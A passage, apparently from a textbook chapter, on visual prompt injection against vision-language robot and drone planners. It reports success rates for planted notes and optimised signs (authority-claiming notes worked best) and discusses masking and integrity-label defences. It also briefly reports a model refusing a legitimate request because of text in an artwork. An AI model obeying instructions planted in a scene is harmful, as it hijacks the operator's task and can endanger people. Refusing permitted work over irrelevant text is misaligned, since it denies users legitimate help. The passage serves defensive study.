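| Succeeded despite masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate in the third row is almost exactly the product of the two rows above it. Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but obeyed them less often, so the two were about equally vulnerable. Notes that claimed official authority were the most effective, while ordinary-looking labels and a neutral greeting never worked. A more detailed command from the operator did not help. When the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini succeeded more often, partly because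 a note could then replace the rule.

These models are well behind current ones, and they planned from still photographs without moving a robot. The notes were also fairly simple. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, optimised both the wording and the appearance of signs. In simulation, their signs succeeded in up to 72.8% of attacks on a drone choosing an emergency landing site, 81.8% on a driving system and 95.5% on a system that tracks objects from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate was above 87%. The attacker needed to know the task and be able to query the model, but did not need access to its internals. Qwen's 5.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand a more determined attacker.

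Some studies insert misleading text directly into the robot's observations instead of showing it to a camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) does this and treats its success rates as an upper bound, since a real robot would sometimes misread a sign.

Masking was the best defence in the sorting test, but many robots need to read, for example to find a shelf or identify a medicine. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm that was told to pack a toy that sat next to a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. Its unprotected model ignored the warning. In another trial, the words in a nearby artwork made the same model refuse a legitimate request. A robot has to heed relevant warnings without obeying all the text it sees.

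If a vision-language model chose where the running example's drone should land, the camera would be both the operator's best evidence and an entry point for attacks. The camera could accurately show a misleading sign on a roof, the image would match the map, and the location check would succeed, but the planner could still follow the sign. The threat model therefore has to record separately whether a source is reliable as evidence and whether the planner may take instructions from it.

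The designer could apply the idea behind integrity labels by letting text in the scene make the drone stop or ask the operator, but never give it a new destination. The drone would then respond to a genuine warning. An attacker could still halt it with a sign, so the drone would need the same limit on repeated hovering as one facing false alarms.
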